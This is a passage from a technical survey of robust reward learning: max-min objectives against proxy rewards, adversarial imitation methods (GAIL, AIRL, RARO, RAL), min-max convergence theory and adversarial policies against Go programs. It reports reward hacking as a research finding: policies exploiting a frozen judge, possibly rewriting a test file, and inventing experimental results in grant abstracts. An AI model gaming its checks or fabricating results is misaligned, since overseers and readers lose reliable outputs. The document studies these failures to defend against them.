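where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but is uncorrelated with R̂. The adversary controls only W. The first term contributes r · G to the policy's true gain. For the second, think of the policy's departure from the reference policy as an arrow of length √χ². Its component in the direction of the proxy has length G, so the rest has length √(χ² − G²). The adversary does most damage by pointing W directly against the rest, which gives

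true gain ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 2, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If χ² = 5, it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. Both policies have the same proxy gain, but the second differs more from the reference policy in ways that the proxy does not measure.

The guarantee is positive only if G exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². At a correlation of 0.8, more than 60% of the arrow's length must lie in the direction of the proxy. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 95%, which leaves little room for other changes in behaviour.

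For a single response to a prompt, a policy with a positive guarantee always exists if the proxy is bounded below and Π allows every policy. One such policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by 1 + 0.5 · R̂, which makes an output one standard deviation above the mean 1.5 times as likely. The probabilities stay nonnegative if no output scores more than two standard deviations below the mean. The proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, exactly the square of the gain, so the adversary has nothing to exploit. At a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain is 0.4, twice that of the first policy in the example, although the proxy gain is half as large.

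ORPO's objective is similar but penalizes less when the proxy's correlation r with the true reward is low. ORPO weights its penalty by √(1 − r²), while the max-min objective, divided by r to put it on the same scale, uses √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.9 the weights are 0.44 and 0.48, but at r = 0.3 they are 0.95 and 3.2. ORPO also penalizes movement in the proxy's direction, which the adversary cannot exploit.

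### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the two methods on versions of the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks described earlier, and on a language model trained with human-preference data. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. In the table, higher is better throughout. The worst case is the gain over the reference policy under the adversary's reward, in standard deviations:

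| Environment | r | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands for true reward) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
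| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy had the better worst case in all five environments, by a very large margin in the first two. Its true reward was higher than ORPO's on the pandemic and insulin tasks and lower on the other three. In the pandemic task, ORPO's true reward was lower than the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. The comparison of true rewards somewhat favours ORPO, because its settings were chosen for the highest true reward, which developers could not observe in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose their own method's correlation by its worst-case result.

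All five max-min policies have a negative worst case, so none has a certified improvement. The reference policy has a worst case of exactly zero because improvement is measured relative to it, so exact optimization would never return a policy with a negative worst case. Training produced policies that did better than the reference policy on the true reward but worse on the objective that training was meant to maximize.

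Part of the difficulty is estimating χ². Both methods train a discriminator network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and derive the ratio μ_π/μ_ref from its output. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss on the traffic task stayed near 1.4, about what a network would get by guessing. With more training, the loss fell below 0.2. The extra training alone raised ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8 on the insulin task, and from −1.51 to −1.09 on the tomato task, where ORPO then beat the max-min policy. But it also lowered the true reward on the traffic and tomato tasks.

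Results were also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. The researchers trained max-min policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of the four tasks other than the language model. In 23 of these 36 settings, the policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. On the traffic task, an r of 0.3 gave −750, while 0.1 gave −1,428 and 0.9 gave −1,337.

A high assumed correlation r can fail because the true correlation is lower, which puts the true reward outside the set. A low r should be safe in theory, because when the proxy gain is positive, lowering r only weakens the guarantee, which still holds if the true correlation is higher. The researchers attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. But an exact solution would do no worse than the reference policy, so errors in estimation or optimization are a more likely cause, at least where the true correlation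 was above r.

The method did better with a smaller uncertainty set, in which the adversary could only choose non-negative weights for known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. With this set, it earned a true reward of −675 on the traffic task and −9.9 on the pandemic task, compared with −750 and −11.0 for the general version. Its worst cases within the smaller set were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65, so it did certify an improvement over the reference policy. The certificate depends on having the right features. When the adversary could use the features of the true reward, including ones missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

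Developers can also use the adversary's weights to see what to fix. For ORPO's pandemic policy, the worst-case reward put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, which the proxy had left out. A developer could then add political cost to the proxy.

### Estimating the correlation

Developers can estimate r by labelling a sample of the reference policy's outputs with their true reward. If 100 labelled outputs show a correlation of 0.5, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious developer would use 0.34. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest this procedure but did not use it in their experiments. These labels are easier to get than those an auditor needs, because they concern ordinary outputs that nobody has optimized to mislead the people judging them.

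The correlation is an average, so it can be high even if the proxy fails badly on a few outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces one kind of output once in 10,000 responses, and the proxy overrates it by 10 standard deviations but is otherwise perfect. The correlation is still above 0.99, and a sample of 100 labels would probably contain no such output. The formula accounts for this error only by giving a poor guarantee to any policy that produces the output often. For a policy that always produced this output, √χ² would be about 100, and even a correlation of 0.99 would let the adversary subtract up to 14 points.

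### Outputs the reference policy never produces

The correlation is defined only over the reference policy's outputs. If the reference policy never produces an output, the adversary can make that output's true reward arbitrarily low without affecting the correlation. The guarantee therefore applies only to policies that avoid all such outputs.

The worst-case figures in the experiments leave out trajectories that visit states and actions the reference policy did not visit. On the tomato task, ORPO's policy spent 0.025% of its time on such states and actions, and the max-min policy spent 0.001%. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator detected none for any policy, but the researchers warn that it may have missed rare events.

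A language model gives almost every response some small probability, so the guarantee formally covers nearly all of them, but it is too weak to be useful for rare ones. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, √χ² is about 1,000. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 5, the guaranteed true gain is about −596. The formula gives the same result for an excellent new solution as for an exploit with the same score and rarity. To tell them apart, developers have to produce such responses and label them, as they would in the game between attacker and auditor.

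## Adversarial imitation learning

Robust methods need some source for the set of plausible rewards. Demonstrations by an expert can replace most of that information. Imitation learning looks for a policy as close as possible to an expert's, as Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, defines it. In the adversarial version, one player picks the reward that best separates the expert from the learner, and the learner changes its policy to shrink the difference:

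min over π of max over R in 𝓡 of [V_{π_E}(R) − V_π(R)]

Here π_E is the expert's policy and 𝓡 is a class of possible rewards. Developers keep the policy and usually discard the reward, but in the game between attacker and auditor they keep the reward instead of the policy.

### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate what they want more easily than they can specify how to trade off speed against safety. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A policy's average reward is then the same weighted sum of its average features, so the players need to compare only those averages.

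Suppose the expert's average features are (0.6, 0.4), the learner's are (0.5, 0.4), and each weight lies between −1 and 1. The learner's shortfall is 0.1 times the first weight, so it is at most 0.1 under every reward in the class, and it reaches 0.1 when that weight is 1. When several features differ, the largest shortfall is the sum of the absolute differences, a bound that lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace to Abbeel and Ng.

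Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from any policy. It picks the reward weights under which the expert most outperforms the policies found so far, trains a new policy on that reward, and repeats. They show that it stops after a few rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

The final policy may have to be a random mixture of the policies from different rounds. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains why, when such mixtures are allowed, it does not matter which player moves first. Either the class contains a classifier that the imitator cannot fool, or some mixture of the imitator's strategies fools every classifier in the class.

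In general, if the largest shortfall over 𝓡 is ε, the learner earns at most ε less than the expert under any reward in 𝓡. This guarantee is about one policy, as in a robust Markov decision process, and it has limits of its own:

- It compares the learner with the expert, while the 2ε bound compares a trained policy with the best one available. If the expert earns 0.3 less than the best policy, a learner with ε = 0.1 may earn 0.4 less.
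- The true reward must belong to 𝓡. A learner that matches a driver's average speed and lane position could still follow other cars too closely if distance is not among the features.
- Developers know the expert only from samples. If a feature is present in 60% of 100 demonstrations, the standard error is 0.05, so a measured difference of 0.1 could easily be 0.2.

### When the learner may beat the expert

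With weights between −1 and 1, the learner is penalized for doing more of something than the expert, even if more is better. If the learner's features rise to (0.7, 0.5), the reward player sets both weights to −1 and the shortfall is 0.2.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) avoids this by using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Developers must then know which direction is good for each feature, but they don't need to know how much each feature matters. Under every such reward, the learner with features (0.7, 0.5) earns 0.1 more than the expert. The value of the game can therefore be negative, and Syed and Schapire show that their algorithm may produce a policy substantially better than the expert's.

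The algorithm uses multiplicative weights, a general method for playing a matrix game repeatedly. In each round, the learner plays a good response to the current weights, then the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert. The method also works without an expert. With the expert's term removed, the learner maximizes its reward under the worst weights, which is the robust problem with the weights as the uncertainty set.

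### Generative adversarial imitation learning

A short list of features rarely describes a complex skill. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) instead starts from a class of rewards that contains every function of state and action. If the learner visits any state-action pair more or less often than the expert, some reward in this class gives the two different expected returns. The learner can therefore match the expert's return under every reward only by matching the expert's occupancy measure, μ_E.

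Inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same policy less directly, by inferring a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then training a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon prove that, with no restriction on the reward, these two steps produce a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward assigns a value to each state and action, and these values adjust until the learner's visits match the expert's. Developers who want only the policy can therefore skip inferring a reward.

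Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of demonstrations, because it would forbid every state and action that happens not to appear in them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a softer measure of difference. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert, and the players solve

min over π of max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

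where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ is a weight. (In the original paper, D is the probability that the pair came from the learner.) The best discriminator for a fixed policy is

D(s, a) = μ_E(s, a) / (μ_E(s, a) + μ_π(s, a))

This is the auditor's formula from Adversarial Reward Auditing, with the expert's behaviour in place of the preferred responses. Substituting it into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant and the entropy term. The divergence is zero only if the two measures are equal.

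In an example with one state and two actions, the expert chooses the first action 80% of the time and the learner chooses it 50% of the time. The best discriminator scores the first action 0.62 and the second 0.29, so the learner gains by choosing the first more often. The divergence is 0.10. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that, for any reward between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most the square root of the divergence, here 0.32. The largest possible shortfall is actually 0.30, which occurs when the reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second.

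A real discriminator is a network of limited size, and if it fails to detect a difference between the learner's behavior and the expert's, it underestimates the divergence between them. Imitation therefore needs a strong reward player, whereas the guarantee in the game between attacker and auditor depends on a strong policy player.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. One baseline was behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its errors compound because one mistake can lead to states that the demonstrations do not cover. If the chance of a mistake is 1% per step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested. On a four-legged "ant" robot, methods with linear reward classes did worse than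 random actions. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had when they learned from the true reward.

### A discriminator that learns nothing more

If GAIL training reaches equilibrium, as convergence theorems guarantee for some simplified versions, the learner behaves exactly like the expert and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) concludes that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. If developers froze it and trained a new policy on its output, every policy would earn the same reward. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) also does not count GAIL as full inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover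 the reward.

The formula gives one half only for behaviour that both the expert and the learner show. For behaviour that neither shows, it gives zero divided by zero, so the data doesn't constrain the discriminator there. A new policy trained on the frozen network could drift towards whatever behaviour the network happens to score highly.

Unlike a discriminator, an auditor must produce a score that still separates good outputs from bad ones after the attacker has finished, because developers will train new policies on that score. If the two-sided gap falls to zero for every policy, the learned reward gives each policy its true value and so ranks them all correctly, whereas a discriminator at equilibrium does not rank them at all.

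The labels differ too, because in imitation learning all outputs the expert would not give are labeled as bad, including improvements. In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the expert always gives B and the learner tries A, the best discriminator gives A a score of 0, the same as it would give C. Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights allow improvements only because developers have already said which features are good.

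### Recovering a reusable reward

Fu and colleagues change the discriminator so that it contains a reward that developers can keep. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a learned function f and the learner's known probability for each action:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

At equilibrium, D is still one half, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability for the action, so f = log π_E(a | s). If the expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, f is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second. So f is still higher for the expert's usual choice, even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the expert from the learner.

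The function f works as a reward only if the expert chooses good actions more often than bad ones. Suppose A is the best output, but the expert gives B 90% of the time, C 9% and A 1%. Then f is −0.1 for B, −2.4 for C and −4.6 for A, so the best output gets the lowest score. AIRL rules out such an expert by assuming that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy with the randomness that an entropy bonus adds.

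Even with an optimal expert, f may fail in a changed environment, because many rewards lead to the same best policy. For any function Φ of the state and discount factor γ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Researchers call this reward shaping. In a maze, f might reward turning left because left leads towards the goal. If someone then blocks that route, f still rewards turning left.

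AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward particular actions, and the second part accounts for the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. They also prove that any reward that leads to the right policy in every environment must depend only on the state.

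In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version that could also reward actions did little better than random behaviour when the transitions changed. The researchers then learned a reward from the ant robot, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy:

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, transferred directly | −58.8 |
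| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it earned only 41% of the score possible with the true reward. Restricting the reward to the state also lowered performance when no transfer was involved. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one and 1,811 for the expert. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the conditions on the environment, studies how transfer depends on the algorithm that trains the policy, and proposes a hybrid of two algorithms to improve transfer.

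AIRL comes closer than GAIL to what an auditor must produce, but its theorem only shows that it recovers a reward under ideal conditions. The ant experiment changed the environment, whereas the transitions in text generation are always the same. A reward for text instead has to withstand policies that write things neither the expert nor the learner wrote, and the theorem does not bound the reward's errors on such text after ordinary, imperfect training.

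### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

Two systems, from November 2025 and October 2026, apply adversarial imitation to language models that reason before they answer. Both learn from example answers that don't include the reasoning behind them, and neither uses a verifier in training.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). One language model plays both roles. As the policy, it answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the players earned these rewards:

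| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess once the policy matches the expert, and its random verdicts then disturb a policy that is already good. Allowing ties solves this practical form of the equilibrium problem. The critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure, and after about 150 training steps it declared one in around 70% of cases. Ties also mean the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players' rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and 1 after any other verdict.

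The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, which asks for an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, and on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. The table compares accuracy with the best competing method that used no verifier and with reinforcement learning on a verifier's reward:

| Task and model size | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
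| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an expression takes one calculation, but stayed 7 to 10 points behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. In poetry, judged by GPT-5, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO beat the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after ordinary supervised training on those originals.

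On DeepMath, the smallest model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full design. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the critic could not reason, because the critic then declared a tie every time. It fell to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers and to 35.4% without a replay buffer.

The critic was still useful after training, unlike GAIL's discriminator at equilibrium. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. This is a mild test of a frozen reward, because choosing among 16 answers puts far less optimization pressure on the reward than training a new policy against it.

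For mathematics problems, the critic is instructed to determine which answer is correct, and in a published example it solves the integral before choosing. Some of its skill therefore comes from what the language model already knew about mathematics, so it did not have to work out the standard of quality from the examples alone.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), is closer to GAIL. The judge receives a prompt and one final answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer is a reference answer. That probability is the policy's reward, except that badly formatted responses get zero. The judge produces a single token and cannot reason first. To keep the judge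 from getting too far ahead of the policy, the researchers skip most of its updates while its accuracy is above a threshold.

They first tested RAL on three tasks with exact verifiers, which they used only to measure the results. The policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve a version of Countdown by editing a Python file, or work out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text code for its structure. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively:

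| Training | Multiplication (accuracy) | Countdown-Code (average reward) | Molecular formula (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier's reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier's reward times judge's score | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge tested | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

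In Countdown-Code, a readable solution that fails the test still earns 0.2, so these averages are higher than the share of problems solved.

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks. Its small leads were within the margin of error, and it trained for longer. On the chemistry task, RAL's lead over the verifier was too large to be due to chance. The training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a verifier when every answer is wrong. It can still learn from a judge that scores some wrong answers above others. Plain supervised training did better than both on this task, which suggests that the task hardly needs explicit reasoning.

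The judge's size made a large difference. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse. A judge with 14 billion parameters came close to the verifier's results, and one with 32 billion, about 19 times the size of the policy, surpassed them after 4,000 steps. The 2016 proposal held that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks. These results suggest a way to measure that requirement, by comparing the sizes of the two models, though on the chemistry task a judge the same size as the policy was enough to beat the verifier's reward.

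### Beyond surface cues

Bou and colleagues argue that the game can by itself keep the policy from learning only to copy the style of the references. Such a judge might at first separate the two sources by length, format or choice of words. Once the policy has copied one of these surface features, that feature no longer helps the judge, which must look for deeper differences.

Multiplication is a good test because a bare number leaves almost no room for style. A judge can reject many wrong products with simple checks. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 must end in 2. Once the policy gets the last digit right, only a more demanding check will expose the remaining errors. Consistent with this account, larger judges gave scores that followed the size of the policy's errors more closely, particularly late in training, and the policy became accurate on problems it had not seen.

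The judge's overall accuracy on this task fell towards 50%, yet its scores still favoured answers with smaller errors. Both can happen shortly before equilibrium. If 95% of the policy's answers are correct, and therefore identical to the references, the best possible judge gives correct answers a score of 0.51 and wrong answers 0. It identifies the source correctly only 52.5% of the time, but it always distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. At equilibrium the policy makes no mistakes, so the judge gets no more examples of wrong answers and nothing in its training stops it from forgetting how to recognize them.

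Correct answers that differ from the references are a harder case. Countdown problems usually have several solutions, and the judge's accuracy on Countdown-Code stayed above chance throughout. The researchers suggest that the judge may have recognized the kinds of solutions the reference model would not have written. Such a judge penalizes correct answers for differing from the references, and imitation penalizes improvements for the same reason.

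Countdown-Code also makes one kind of reward hacking measurable, because the policy returns both its solution and the file that tests it, and could rewrite the test so that any solution passes. Bou and colleagues saw little test rewriting. This result is weaker than it sounds, since the judge's prompt states whether the policy changed the test file. No reference solution changes it, so an edited file identifies an answer as the policy's. The prompt also lists the rules for a valid solution, just as the multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products. The experiments show that a co-trained judge can learn to apply a standard described to it. They provide less evidence that it would discover the standard, or an unknown exploit, from examples alone.

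In another experiment, the judge had more to learn from the references, which were 5,000 abstracts of medical and biomedical papers. The policy's prompt asked only for a plausible research abstract, and the judge's prompt did not name the field either. With a co-trained judge of 14 billion parameters, the share of biomedical abstracts rose to almost 100%, and the topics stayed about as varied as before training. The researchers also trained a policy against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a real abstract with each generated one and the information that the real ones were biomedical. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic.

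This is a clear case of a policy exploiting a fixed judge, and it supports continuing to train the judge. It does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the two judges were different models and only one was ever trained on the references. The more relevant test for an auditor would be to freeze RAL's own judge at the end of training and train a new policy against it, but RAL treats the judge as something to discard after training.

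### Grant abstracts

The last experiment had no verifier at all. Given only the title of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote the abstract, with a judge of 235 billion parameters. Evaluators then saw the title with the real abstract and a generated one, and tried to pick out the generated one. The table gives the share of wrong choices, so 50% means that they could only guess:

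| Writer of the generated abstract | Biomedical scientists | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before RAL | 44% | At most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Policy after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The scientists could not tell the trained policy's abstracts from real ones. But the untrained policy had already misled them 44% of the time, so with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, their results show only a modest improvement. The language models' results changed far more, but the models still identified the generated abstract in about two thirds of cases, so there were still differences that the scientists did not notice. Bou and colleagues also read a sample of the abstracts and found that later ones had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and with experiments designed to rule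 out other explanations.

The policy invented those findings, since it had only the title to work from. One generated abstract, which misled all five language models and most of the scientists, describes a treatment for kidney injury that had outperformed the leading drug candidate in mice. Real grant abstracts report preliminary results, so a judge that rewards resemblance to them also rewards making up results. Like the auditor that cannot tell output A from output C, the judge cannot tell real results from invented ones. A larger judge would not solve the problem, because neither the title nor the abstract shows whether anyone ran the experiment. The researchers propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, so the judge can check the claims against them.

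## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Developers train the attacker and the auditor with small gradient steps, which can fail to reach an equilibrium even when each player controls a single number. The final reward's largest gap, the ε in the 2ε bound, may then be far above the value of the game, so developers have to measure the gap.

### Gradient steps that spiral outward

Take the payoff f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to make it small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player can gain by moving. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, their new positions are

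x − ηy and y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.01^50, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but do not reverse it.

If the second player uses the new x in its update, as in systems that train the players in turn, the players circle the equilibrium at a bounded distance and never settle. The extragradient method brings them closer to it. Each player first computes where an ordinary step would take them both, then steps from the original position using the gradient at that later point. With the same step size, the distance to the equilibrium falls to 61% of its original value after 100 steps. A penalty that pulls a player towards a fixed point can also make the players spiral inward, so KL penalties may stabilize training, although they usually move the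 equilibrium.

### Averaging over the rounds

If players cycle around an equilibrium, the average of their choices may still approach it. Outputs A and C in the earlier example have true rewards of 1 and 0, but the auditor must give both the same score s. If the attacker always gives A, the auditor's best response is s = 1. The attacker then switches to C, the auditor responds with s = 0, and the attacker returns to A. Each score in this cycle is wrong by 1 on one of the outputs. Their average is 0.5, which is the auditor's equilibrium choice and is never wrong by more than 0.5.

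This works more generally when the payoff f(π, R̂) is concave in the attacker's choice and convex in the auditor's, and both players have low regret over T rounds compared with their best fixed choices in hindsight. Let f̄ be the average payoff over the rounds. By convexity, a policy's payoff against the average reward is at most its average payoff against the individual rewards. No fixed policy can beat f̄ by more than the attacker's regret divided by T, so

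max over π of f(π, average R̂) ≤ f̄ + (attacker's regret)/T

The same argument for the auditor gives

min over R̂ of f(average π, R̂) ≥ f̄ − (auditor's regret)/T

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the duality gap of the average strategies is at most the sum of the regrets divided by T. This bound underlies the saddle-point theorem for learned simulators. The regret of standard no-regret methods grows like the square root of T, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

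This proof averages scores, not network weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input z by two weights, a and b. It outputs z both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1, but averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then outputs zero for every input. The slowly moving copy of the auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing averages weights in this way, so it may steady training, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to it. Developers could instead average the scores of many saved versions of the reward model, or train one new network to imitate that average, though the imitation would add errors.

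Low regret for the auditor alone guarantees less. For learned simulators, Dann and colleagues prove that if the simulator's regret grows more slowly than T, its average value gap over the rounds also vanishes, provided the class contains an accurate simulator. That average pairs each round's simulator only with that round's policy, so a new policy could still expose a large error in the last simulator, the one developers would keep.

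### Convergence proofs for GAIL

Researchers have proved convergence for some versions of GAIL, which also sets a policy against a reward. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed nonlinear features. It gives conditions under which alternating gradient steps approach a stationary point, where no small change noticeably helps either player. The policy at that point may be far from the best one, because the problem is not convex-concave.

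They also bound the error from having a limited number of demonstrations. The bound shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of recorded steps and grows with the complexity of the reward class. A richer discriminator can detect more differences from the expert, but it therefore needs more demonstrations to do so reliably.

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove that several versions of GAIL find the best policy overall. In each round, the reward player nearly solves its own problem before the policy takes one step. After T rounds the error is proportional to 1/√T for most versions and 1/T for one of them. The proof has three main assumptions:

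- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Under every policy, the states that the learner visits settle into a stable distribution.
- The objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each policy then has a single most revealing reward, which gradient ascent can find.

Developers can obtain strong concavity by subtracting a penalty on the reward's parameters, but this weakens the guarantee on the learner's performance. If training comes within 0.01 of the optimum and the penalty can be as large as 0.05, the learner may still fall short of the expert by 0.06. If the reward is a neural network, the penalty would also have to outweigh the network's curvature, so it might need to be large.

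An auditor needs a guarantee about the reward instead of the policy, which reverses the roles. The attacker must then come close to maximizing its payoff in every round, but that payoff is generally not concave in the weights of a language model.

### Why the general problem is hard

If the payoff is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's, algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium efficiently. When the players are neural networks, the payoff usually has neither property. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that no efficient general algorithm exists for such payoffs, even for the modest goal of finding an approximate stationary point. In their setting, each player controls d numbers between 0 and 1, and the algorithm can query the payoff and its gradient at any point. For some smooth payoffs,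 every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d, even with unlimited computing time between them.

Minimizing a single function is far easier than solving a min-max problem, where a step that helps one player can undo the other's progress. Gradient descent on a single function needs at most about 1/ε² steps to find a point where no small move improves the function by more than ε, or roughly 10,000 steps for ε = 0.01, because every step measurably improves the same function.

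*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) showed that checking whether a solution exists is NP-hard. It also showed that finding an approximate local solution is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria and has no known efficient algorithm. Its proof of hardness used constraints that tie the players' choices together, which an attacker and an auditor do not have, so it left open whether the difficulty came from those constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved hardness without them.

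*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) gives a hardness result for problems with only two dimensions. The result can matter only at very high precision, since a grid with a spacing of 0.01 covers a unit square with about 10,000 points. The paper notes that weaker goals, which resemble correlated equilibria, avoid the hardness. The solutions to these weaker problems are probability distributions over pairs of strategies, whereas developers need a single reward to train on.

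These proofs all use payoffs built to be difficult, and those from a real reward model may be much easier. Finding the global minimum of a general function is also intractable, yet neural networks train well. The results do rule out a general guarantee that gradient training will succeed. Even reaching a stationary point would not be enough for the 2ε bound, because an attacker that cannot improve by small changes may still have missed the largest gap.

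### Repeated attacks on superhuman Go programs

The closest large test of repeated attack and defence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it. Human experts learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

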